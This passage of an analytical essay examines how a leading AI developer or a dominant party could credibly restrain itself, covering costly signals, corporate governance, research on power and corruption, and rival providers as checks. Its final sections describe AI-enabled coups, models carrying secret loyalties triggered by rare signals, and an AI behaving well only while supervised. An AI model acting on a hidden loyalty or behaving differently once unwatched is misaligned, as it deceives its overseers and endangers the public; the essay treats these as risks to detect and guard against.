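The gain rises because a dominant party can take more and keep it. The chance of punishment falls because its customers have nowhere else to go and governments may depend on it. The punishment would have to be 10,000, a hundred times as large as before, to restrain the dominant party in the last row. A party that values keeping its word for its own sake might behave better, but outsiders would then be relying on its character again.

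In one remedy Fearon mentions, the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. In the classical balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A leading AI developer could do the equivalent by sharing chips, research or model weights with its rivals. Its promise of restraint would then be believable because the rivals could resist it, so it would no longer be on course to become dominant.

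### The proposals in *Demonstrating Restraint*

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) looked for ways to make such a promise believable without giving up the lead. They imagined that the United States was about to acquire AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, and asked how it could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as countries. They argued that reassurance would serve American interests, because a frightened adversary might attack before the United States pulled ahead.

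Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The power shift problem is that a promise has to bind the United States as it will be after it gains the advantage. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. The type shift problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and the existing ones may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. In their model, an adversary that sees a chance p of being trampled will hold back only if

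p ≤ c/V,

where c is the cost of fighting early and V is the cost of being trampled. If being trampled is 20 times as bad as an early war, a 5% chance is the most that the adversary will tolerate.

Political scientists have long studied costly signals, which are ways of backing up words by giving up or risking something. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Example | Does it discourage breaking the promise? |
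|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if the state breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Yes, but perhaps not enough |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever the state does later | The expense of mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever the state does | The upkeep of a foreign military base | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if the state keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the sum is large enough |

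Sunk and instalment costs fail as signals of restraint because an aggressive state gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one does. It would accept these costs, wait until it had the advantage, and then attack. Raising the costs doesn't help, because any high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one.

Tied hands and reducible costs can make a promise of restraint credible by making domination unprofitable even for an aggressive state. In the basic version of the model, they don't reveal whether the state is aggressive, because an aggressive state would send the same signal. The penalty for breaking the promise must be at least as large as everything an aggressive state could gain, and reputation is unlikely to provide a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly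 if the United States benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make the promise credible.

A foreclosure guarantee would go further and make trampling impossible. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities, or that refused to use them whoever gave the order. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Even if the United States succeeded, its adversaries would have to check the models they knew about and find out whether there were secret ones. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the restriction. Locking the restriction into every later generation might prevent such a successor,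 but developers need to be able to change a model's goals when they find a mistake.

### What a government could do

Most of the measures that Patell and Guest think the United States could start now are modest. It could talk regularly with its adversaries about AI and appoint officials with a record of restraint. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. It could also require audits and a public process for any change to these documents. For weapons that AI helps to invent, it could end the waivers that let the Pentagon brief only a few members of Congress on certain secret programmes, and declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression.

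Congress could also demand a larger say before the president uses force, but the rules would be difficult to draft. Patell and Guest show this with a 2014 war powers bill, which defined significant armed conflict to include combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. A first strike by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. Covert action has a separate loophole, because a president who doesn't tell Congress beforehand only has to do so "in a timely fashion", and the two branches have disagreed about what that means. Tightening these rules too publicly could also backfire by suggesting to other countries that the United States already expected to have such weapons.

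The more speculative measures would impose real penalties:

- Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If it got them back on a fixed date, it could simply wait until then. Patell and Guest therefore suggest putting AI chips permanently in another country, where the United States could use them remotely and the host could seize or destroy them.
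- Active shields would be weapons that could fire only after an attack. Adversaries would need proof that most of the American arsenal worked this way, and that its owners couldn't trick the sensors into detecting an attack that had not happened.
- Automatic degradation would disable something valuable after an American first strike, for example by cutting the power to military data centres.

All three would have to survive an attempt by a much more powerful United States to get around them. It might retake the chips by force, for instance, though it would have to attack its adversary at the same time. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should.

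They conclude that a credible promise of restraint is hard to make when adversaries are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. It is easier when adversaries doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to override others' interests. Adversaries may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to last until they do.

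This more hopeful case depends on doubts that may not last. Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 20% chance that the United States would use it. The risk is 3%, below the 5% limit in the earlier example. If new evidence showed that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the risk would rise to 20%, even though American intentions hadn't changed. Such reassurance could get countries through an uncertain period, but a weaker party shouldn't dismantle its defences because of it.

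### OpenAI's promises

Courts and regulators can sometimes enforce a company's promises, so how much a promise of restraint is worth depends largely on who could punish the company for breaking it and whether the company can change the terms itself.

OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The cap was a well-designed promise because it would have mattered most if OpenAI became dominant. An investor whose $1 billion grew to $500 billion would have kept only $100 billion, and the rest would have gone to the nonprofit.

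OpenAI removed the cap long before any such fortune existed. Its restructuring, completed in October 2025, gave all its investors ordinary stock whose value can rise without limit (OpenAI, *Our structure*). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI. OpenAI had previously excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence.

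Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the change in *Built to benefit everyone*. He pointed out that the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and that the more the company succeeded, the more the foundation could spend on its charitable work. But this also means the foundation can lose billions by stopping the company from doing something profitable.

OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the company, since it appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI originally planned to end this control, and the nonprofit kept it largely because state officials could object. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, spent more than a year examining OpenAI's proposals. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the concessions California obtained, including commitments to use charitable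 assets for their intended purpose and to prioritize safety.

Most of the foundation directors who would have to overrule the company's board also sit on it. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an audit by critics of the company, counts only two of the 11 who do not. The agreement with California required OpenAI to add the second within a year, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The critics conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent. They also point out that it dropped explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission.

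An earlier board had found that legal control was not enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. They had no duty to increase profits, so the law allowed them to put the mission first. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares forced them to reverse the decision. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The board could dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for his successor or invest in the company.

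OpenAI's other promises have been even less binding. Nobody outside the company could enforce the Charter's pledge to step aside for a safety-conscious rival, and the newer principles omit that pledge. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models, because investors might otherwise push it to put their expectations first. He added that waiting too long would be "bad for the world" (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*). His concern about investors is reasonable, but he can change his mind at any time and would lose only some credibility.

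### Anthropic's trust and Google's principles

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and designed a different kind of restraint. Their Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The timetable in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* depended on how much time had passed and how much money the company had raised. The terms allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent.

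By October, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public, it had changed how its board would be chosen. The board is to have seven seats, according to an Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The trust elects three directors by itself. Other shareholders elect three more, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must agree to the appointment and to any removal. The trust still has a formal majority, but it chooses only three of the seven directors on its own authority, whereas it would have chosen three of five under the 2023 plan.

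NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to replace directors and hope the new board acted. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, though the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Even then, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies have used to fend off hostile takeovers.

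These arrangements protect Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks for profit. That is useful, and the founders may well be more careful than a typical shareholder. But someone worried about a dominant developer wants protection from whoever controls it, and here that is mainly the founders.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh the public interest as well as shareholders' profits. The law professor Stavros Gadinis explained the difference to the Associated Press using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors had to sell, whatever they thought of him, but the directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. The form permits restraint but enforces it only weakly, because the company has wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit,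 and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance.

Google has promised less and has no comparable body to enforce its promises. Its 2004 IPO prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which the Associated Press notes was not legally binding. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, among them weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025. In a blog post accompanying the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. DeepMind's founders had also spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without it.

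This record shows that companies revise promises that nobody else can enforce. It doesn't show that dominance causes this, because none of these companies was dominant when it changed its terms. Competition was often the reason. OpenAI needed more capital than investors with capped returns would provide, and Google cited a global race. Thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as making clear that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Someone who favours a single careful developer could reasonably argue that a company without rivals would have been under less pressure to break these promises. But breaking them would also have carried less risk, because its customers and staff would have had nowhere better to go.

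### Rules that bind the model

A company's own AI could in principle refuse to help it seize power. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids them to assist any attempt to gain extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic makes the request. This is close to a guarantee that the company can't seize power, because a company that relied on AI for most of its work would have trouble carrying out a plan that its AI refused to help with.

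But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the models. In the January version, it limited the constitution to its mainline public models and acknowledged that some specialised models did not fully fit it. Research cited by Patell and Guest has also shown that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove this kind of training cheaply. So outsiders would need to know that the developer's internal models followed the same rule and that nobody had altered them since the last inspection. A published rule still makes a secret change riskier, because it gives employees something definite to object to. The rule would be worth more if an outside body could test the internal models and had to approve any change to the rule.

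### Dominant powers that bound themselves

The political scientist John Ikenberry described a more encouraging precedent in *After Victory* (2001). He argued that states which emerge from a great war far stronger than the others sometimes choose to limit their own power. After 1945 the United States helped to create institutions such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund, which gave its allies a regular say and made its own behaviour more predictable. In Ikenberry's account, both sides benefited. Weaker countries had less reason to fear domination or abandonment, and the United States got their cooperation without constant coercion, under rules that would still serve it after its lead had shrunk.

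That last motive depends on the leader expecting to decline. A developer that is six months ahead and knows how quickly followers catch up has good reason to accept rules now that will protect it later. A party with a decisive strategic advantage could expect to keep its position indefinitely, so it would not expect to need that protection.

Ikenberry's leading states also needed other people's cooperation. Running an empire by force is expensive, and willing allies supply soldiers, bases and trade. AI developers still depend on others for chips, electricity, staff and customers, which gives outsiders bargaining power for now. An AI system that could do most human work would reduce that dependence, and a developer that could also build its own chips and power stations might hardly need anyone's consent.

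Ikenberry thought democracies could bind themselves more convincingly than other states because outsiders can watch their debates and lobby their governments. Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for keeping evidence out of METR's published assessment, but people can't easily rely on a promise about work they aren't allowed to see.

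The United States after 1945 also lacked the kind of dominance at issue here. The Soviet Union had a huge army and tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, and the Western allies could have become neutral or changed sides. The United States therefore had strong reasons to keep its allies content while the institutions developed. The case is good evidence that a leader can bind itself when it expects competition and needs cooperation. It is much weaker evidence about a leader that does neither, and a government that wanted to bind an AI developer this way would have to act while the developer still needed permits, electricity and customers.

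## Whether a dominant party's good character can be relied on

Nobody could punish a dominant party for breaking its promises, so everyone else would have to rely on its goodwill. The history of kings and dictators suggests that this is risky, but none of them had an AI system that could defeat all their enemies, do all the work in their country and answer any question truthfully. Some AI safety writers think a ruler with such a system would probably behave well and improve with time. If they are right, living at a dominant party's mercy is less dangerous than it sounds, and there is less reason to support weaker developers as protection against it.

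### The argument that secure power improves people

These optimists imagine one person in control of an obedient superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), with no rivals left. They claim that most people wish others well more than they wish them ill. They suspect that powerful people are somewhat worse than average, but still expect most of them to meet this low standard. Most people give strangers something, though usually not much. A ruler whose machines produced almost unlimited wealth could make everyone else rich by giving away a tiny share of it.

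Optimists who think most people are basically good blame the cruelty of past rulers on competition, fear and ignorance. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Russian landowners exploited their serfs for income, and some of the worst abuses seem to have come from landowners close to ruin. Rulers also had good reason to be afraid. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800, and the University of Cambridge reports that 22% of their deaths came from accidents, battles or killings, including 15% from murder.

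Ignorance may have killed more people than malice. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. To meet that target, the party chief slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years, and then he killed himself. Mao Zedong ordered the Chinese to exterminate sparrows for eating grain, but sparrows also ate the insects that destroyed crops, and the campaign helped cause a famine. An honest superintelligence would have warned both governments about the consequences of these plans.

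The optimists rely most on how the ruler would change over decades or centuries. He would be safe from violence but would still face criticism, and he could ask his AI whether his critics had a point. If he wanted flattery instead, he would have to order it, and remembering that order would make it harder to fool himself. Few people could hold a grudge for centuries. The optimists therefore expect most rulers to eventually let others live as they like, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

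By one optimistic estimate, a single ruler has a 90–99% chance of producing a good or very good long-term outcome, and a 1–10% chance of producing a very bad one. A very bad outcome would come mainly from someone truly cruel taking control, since comfort and good advice would not improve such a person. Sadists may make up less than 1% of humanity, but they are more common among people who gain power. These figures are guesses, and nobody has a good way to check them.

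Whether a risk of 1–10% is acceptable depends on how bad the bad outcome would be. Suppose that a terrible ruler is L times as bad as a good ruler is good, compared with having no ruler at all. If p is the chance of getting the terrible one, the gamble pays on average only when

L < (1 − p)/p.

For the gamble to be worth taking, L has to be below 9 if the chance of a bad outcome is 10%, and below 99 if it is 1%. L might well exceed 9, and perhaps 99, for a permanent tyranny that could keep its victims alive for as long as it liked. Someone could therefore accept the optimists' probabilities and still reject the gamble.

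Even the optimists regard a single ruler as a fallback. They would prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet, or that its builders give it good values of its own instead of making it obey one person. They also think a small group would be safer than an individual, since a cruel member would be less likely to gain full control. They favour concentrated control mainly because they fear that dangerous AI in many hands would be worse.

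### Why a safe ruler might still behave badly

Leopold II is an awkward example for the optimists. He treated the Belgians reasonably well while his agents terrorised the Congolese. His temperament was the same in both countries, but the Belgians had a parliament and the Congolese had no way to resist him. This suggests that the gap in power mattered more than his character. The optimists reply that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence would not need people to collect.

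But a ruler who doesn't need people also has little reason to keep them. The early United States did not depend on the labour of Native Americans, and it drove them off their land. Land was scarce, whereas a ruler with the resources of other planets might have enough for everyone. But he might prefer to fill those planets with new beings designed to please him. The optimists have to assume that he would care about the people who already exist, despite their faults.

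Ideology is a harder problem, because goodwill does not protect against it. A ruler could be secure, generous and otherwise well informed, yet fail to see the value of leaving people alone. If he sincerely believed that homosexuality was harmful, he might order gay people into conversion therapy for their own good. He could also try to remake human nature, as Soviet planners once hoped to.

Rulers choose their advisers, so this one might not keep the honest AI that the optimists expect to talk him out of it. The United States government has already demanded AI from Anthropic that would not restrict what the government could do. Even an honest adviser has to decide which questions to raise. An AI that disliked inconsistency might point out contradictions in the ruler's views and lead him towards a tidy moral theory. An equally honest one might tell him, correctly, that he would be happier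 as a Confucian or a Christian. His values after a century would depend heavily on the company that trained his AI, so relying on his character would partly mean relying on the company's.

Comfort could also make a ruler with unlimited power complacent. People often rethink their lives because something has gone wrong, and he could remove every discomfort before learning anything from it. Few people would expect a three-year-old to grow into the best version of himself if he got whatever he asked for and faced difficulties only when he requested them. An adult might do better, but he would still have to choose moral effort over many things he would enjoy more.

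A long reign makes moral correction likely only if nothing ends the ruler's interest in it first. Suppose that each year he has a 1% chance of asking his AI to correct his moral mistakes. He then has a 63% chance of asking within a century and a 95% chance within three. But suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that he will change his own mind in some way that ends his interest for good. The chance that he ever asks is then only about one in three, however long he rules. These rates are invented, but the optimists need to explain why the request for correction is likelier to come first.

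A ruler in no physical danger would still care about status, as plenty of safe people do. If he wanted admiration, he might censor his critics or rewrite the school curriculum. The optimists answer that treating people well is the easiest way to be popular. They add that he could have his AI make everyone admire him, which need not be very harmful in itself. But this second reply weakens their case, because they were counting on criticism to improve the ruler, and people altered to admire him would no longer criticize him.

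### Good behaviour and social pressure

Another explanation of why power corrupts predicts that secure power would make people worse. According to this explanation, people behave well largely because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Others can often see through a pretence, so it is usually easier to become a decent person than to keep pretending to be one. This social pressure works because most people have roughly similar amounts of power and depend on one another.

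A powerful person escapes much of this pressure. He doesn't need other people's approval, and they hide bad news from him. He may also have done wrong while gaining power and then found excuses for it, which would weaken his conscience. Someone with absolute power would no longer need to do wrong to keep it, but he would be more isolated from other people's judgement than anyone has ever been.

A company or government that expects to become dominant will attract people who want to control it, so even if its founders have good character, their successors may not.

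The two sides therefore disagree about where good behaviour comes from. If people are good by nature and fear distorts them, security should improve their behaviour, but if other people's reactions keep them good, security should make it worse. Psychologists have tested parts of both ideas, though only with very small amounts of power.

### Experiments on power

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, reports two experiments in which Swiss business students divided real money. In the first, 162 students were leaders and the rest were followers. A leader could keep the default payment, share more equally, or take more, in which case followers lost six points for every five the leader gained. The researchers varied power by giving leaders one follower or three, and by giving some leaders a fourth, even greedier option. The table shows the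 estimated chance that a leader chose a greedy option.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Before the second experiment, the students said what a responsible leader ought to do, and only about 3% endorsed taking more at the group's expense. Then 168 of them became leaders for 15 rounds. Among those who had rejected the greedy option beforehand, 47% of low-power leaders never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of leaders given extra power. Students who scored higher on a personality test of honesty made fewer greedy choices at first, but honesty did not significantly reduce the effect of power. Power had the largest effect on leaders with high testosterone.

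The finding about honesty matters for anyone hoping to pick a trustworthy leader in advance. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of power and temptation, because the fourth option tripled the leader's extra profit. A greedy choice took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three followers, so the harm may have seemed smaller to leaders with three. The students also wanted the money, whereas a ruler with superintelligence would already have more than he could spend.

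The findings of larger reviews are mixed. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), which combined results from 269,534 participants, found that power makes people pay more attention to rewards, pay less attention to threats, and act with less inhibition. An uninhibited person might be either kinder or crueller. *Out of Control!?* describes research suggesting that power strengthens the tendencies people already have. That would support the optimists' view that good rulers would improve, but keeping the wrong person from gaining control would also become more important.

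Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less. Status means respect, which other people can withdraw. A dominant party would have all the power and no practical need for others' respect. However, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports contrary evidence.

The most relevant review, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), covers experiments that made people feel powerful for a short time and then measured how willing they were to help, give or cooperate. Across 106 results from 14,871 people, there was no significant overall effect. The effect depended on whether other people could see what participants did. When others could see, power made participants more generous by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect. When others couldn't,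 power made them less generous by 0.37 standard deviations, although the confidence interval (−0.76 to 0.02) just includes zero.

One would expect this if powerful people care about their reputations and behave worse when their reputations are safe. It is weak support for the social-pressure explanation, because only 23 of the 106 results came from experiments that clearly made behaviour public or private. Several entries in the list of studies also pair a negative effect with an entirely positive confidence interval, so the exact figures may contain errors.

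Other well-known findings have failed to replicate. In a 2006 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, participants drew a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power more often drew it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to others, which suggested that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that the large Many Labs 3 project failed to reproduce the effect. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) tried again with three samples and found an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means no effect.

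*When those who know do share* tested whether power leads people to withhold useful information from their group. The correlation was 0.24 in the first experiment, 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third. The first experiment alone would make the evidence that power corrupts look much stronger than all three do together.

Some research partly supports the optimists. *Power Corrupts, but Control Doesn't* separates power over other people from control over one's own life. In surveys of 793 and 445 people, power over others predicted more aggression and exploitation, while personal control predicted less. Much of the security the optimists describe is personal control. But their ruler would also have more power over others than anyone in history, and the surveys can't show which effect would be stronger. The finding may be a better argument for giving everyone more control over their own lives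 than for trusting one ruler.

Wealth may not make people selfish either. Psychologists used to report that richer people were less generous and less ethical, but *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* notes that those studies typically had only about 115 participants. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* describes a later review that found the opposite. This modestly supports the optimists, who expect abundance to make generosity easier.

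### Evidence from autocracies

Dictators had far more power than students in a laboratory, and some kept it for decades. Their economies have varied more than those of democracies, with more miracles and more disasters. One possible reason is that some autocrats care deeply about their people and others only about themselves. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) tested this idea on more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. It measured long-term benevolence using indicators such as the priority governments gave to health and education, on the theory that a selfish ruler may want economic growth but has less reason to care about these.

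Democracies scored higher than autocracies in every decade, by more than 0.85 standard deviations after adjusting for other differences between countries. Millemaci and colleagues also looked for an unusually benevolent group of autocracies and found none. At every score, the share of democracies that reached it was at least as large as the share of autocracies. Singapore, the usual example of enlightened one-party rule, did well, but too few autocracies were like it to change the pattern. The researchers conclude that autocracies that grew fast probably did so out of self-interest.

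An optimist could object that the measure can't fully separate kindness from competence, because a well-meaning ruler with bad information may also run poor schools. *The dictator effect* (2014) proposes that long-serving dictators make worse economic decisions because people stop telling them the truth and because power changes their personalities. An honest AI might give the ruler accurate information, but it would do nothing about the change in personality unless the ruler listened to it.

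All of this evidence comes from people who could still lose something. Students in the experiments held power for only an hour, and dictators fear coups. As the optimists say, nobody has observed a person with secure, absolute power, so the historical record can't refute their view, but it can't support it either. They are asking everyone to rely on an untested prediction about human nature, and if it failed, nobody could remove the ruler. The experiments do at least suggest that people's behaviour under power depends on their circumstances, and that a good record from before they had power is weak evidence of what they will do with it.

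### Living under a kind master

Pettit's objection about non-domination applies even to a perfectly kind ruler. A kind master's slave may do whatever he likes for years, but only with permission, and he has to watch his master's moods in case the master withdraws it. Pettit's free citizens can look one another in the eye because none of them depends on another's goodwill.

The more familiar idea of freedom is non-interference. By that standard, a slave is free as long as his master leaves him alone, and people under a superintelligent ruler are free as long as it never gives an order. By Pettit's standard, the ruler's restraint doesn't make them free. The ruler would have to give up its power or share control of it with the people it affects. Governments also interfere in people's lives, but for Pettit a law need not dominate anyone if citizens have enough control over those who make it.

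Consequentialists, who judge arrangements by their results, can accept part of this. Dependence makes people anxious and servile, which counts against having a ruler. But if the ruler is reliably kind and his subjects are thriving and untroubled, a consequentialist has no further objection. People already live with some domination, since a few governments could destroy any city on Earth, and many citizens of democracies feel that they have little say. If concentrating power were the only way to prevent human extinction, few people would refuse because of the loss of status.

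Pettit's view doesn't require anyone to refuse, because domination can be a serious harm without being worse than every other harm. The consequentialist reply also depends on the ruler being reliably kind, which his subjects couldn't check or enforce. A consequentialist who sees even a few per cent chance that the ruler is cruel has a practical reason to want limits on his power, much as people have a reason to buy insurance. The two views recommend different things only if the ruler's kindness is close to certain, or if every way of limiting his power is very dangerous.

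Non-domination is also a demanding standard for anyone supporting a weaker AI developer, because a rival helps only if its existence gives other people some control over how both developers behave. If each developer could ignore the public, people would be dominated by two developers instead of one.

### If the dominant party is an AI system

Optimists and pessimists about human rulers often agree that giving power to an AI with good values would be better than giving it to a person with an obedient AI. Such an AI might have no wish for status or revenge, and it would not have killed to gain power. Research on Swiss students and Soviet officials is little guide to how it would behave.

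In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, also objects to this kind of ruler. He discusses an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tentatively suggests that AI systems in a future economy might distribute resources to people based on what the systems think makes sense to reward. Barak thinks such an AI would resemble a parent with human children and come rather close to a benevolent dictator. He argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have "a monopoly on intelligence". He thinks developers should train their models to behave well, but that a model's personality can't replace the democratic process.

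Barak argues mainly from political history. He credits the success of the United States over 250 years to checks and balances, since its presidents were not all saints or geniuses. He accepts that the dangers of AI are real, but points out that there really were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy years, and Americans still decided later that the loss of liberty had not been worth it. He also doubts that a centralised project would lead to a decentralised future, because revolutions that seize power to free people have often produced authoritarian governments.

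The comparison with presidents has limits, because voters judge a president from a few years of public life, while a developer can put copies of an AI through millions of tests and retrain it when it does badly. That could justify more confidence in an AI's character than anyone could have in a person's. But all those tests would take place while people could still switch the AI off. It might behave well because it is supervised, just as a politician might behave well because of the next election. Nobody can test how it would behave with secure power without first giving it that power.

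An AI's developer chooses the values to train into it and decides when the training has worked, so people living under a benevolent AI would still be living with one company's idea of what is good for them. Pettit's objection would apply unless those people could overrule or replace the AI. If they could, the AI would be more like a civil service than a master, and people would rely less on its kindness than on their power to dismiss it.

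## How rival providers restrain a leader, and when they do not

The most familiar way for a rival to restrain a leading AI developer is to take its customers, who can leave only if they can get similar AI elsewhere. Those who prefer several developers to one also expect competition to make capable AI available to everyone, rivals to catch one another's misconduct, and weaker developers to join forces if the leader abuses its position. Each of these restraints requires different conditions, and a market with many developers may meet none of them.

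### Customers who can leave

A rival limits how badly the leader can treat its customers, but the limit loosens as the rival falls behind. Suppose the leader's model is worth $100 a month to a company after it has paid the bill, the best rival's model would be worth $85, and switching would cost the equivalent of $5 a month. The leader can make its terms up to $20 a month worse before the company gains by leaving. If the rival's model were worth only $40, the leader could make its terms up to $65 a month worse.

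Customers, including large ones, can switch models quickly when they have a reason to. After the US government turned against Anthropic in early 2026, one business partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The partner switched out of fear of the government rather than over any mistreatment by Anthropic.

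But customers mostly leave over harm to themselves. A bank loses nothing if its AI supplier helps a government spy on other people, and the bank may never find out. Customers also cannot restrain a developer that keeps its best model for its own research, because it has no sales of that model to lose.

### Capable AI in other people's hands

When several developers compete to sell their models, the rest of the world gets good AI at a competitive price. Companies, courts and armies that have good AI are harder to cheat or overpower, and they can bargain with developers. A group of large buyers might refuse to buy from any developer that couldn't show its models had no secret loyalty to the people who made them.

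Rival providers can restrain a leader only while the AI they sell is good enough to defend people against the AI the leader keeps to itself. In a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares this to policing, where the police need cars once criminals have them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, so for now people can defend themselves against one company's AI with another's. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could be enough to make rivals' systems useless against the leader's. Cotra warns that if Anthropic were the leader, for example, people might have to rely entirely on Claude for protection against Claude itself.

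Cotra doesn't think that keeping several companies evenly matched is a reliable solution, because it is hard to arrange and a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that the public has access to the same models as the company's staff. She would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Someone outside the company would have to verify compliance with both rules, and the first would put very capable models on the market sooner than a careful developer might like.

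### Finding hidden loyalties

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders of an institution could staff it with AI systems that openly obey them alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it appears to serve its users but acts for one person when it matters. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is good at weapons development, strategy or hacking.

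The dangers reinforce one another. A chief executive with exclusive access to advanced research systems could use them to build AI systems with secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and armed forces might then buy those systems. The plotters would not need to control every weapon. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

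Rival developers are well placed to look for such loyalties. They employ people who know how models are trained and where something could be hidden, and a discovery would win them customers. But they lack access to the leader's training data and code. They can question its public model, yet a loyalty triggered only by a rare signal could go undetected through millions of questions. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, therefore recommends auditing the training data and code as well as the finished model, and having several independent groups try to make the model break its rules. No leader will readily hand its code to a competitor. The competitor would also have a motive to exaggerate what it found, so a neutral party would have to check the accusation.

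More investigators help a great deal if they work independently, because only one honest and competent group has to find a given loyalty. Suppose each group has a 30% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of n groups does is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 30% for one group, 66% for three and 94% for eight. But if half of all loyalties are undetectable by any group's methods, even a thousand groups will miss that half. The leader also gets better at hiding things as its AI improves, so this channel, like the sale of defensive AI, weakens as the lead grows.

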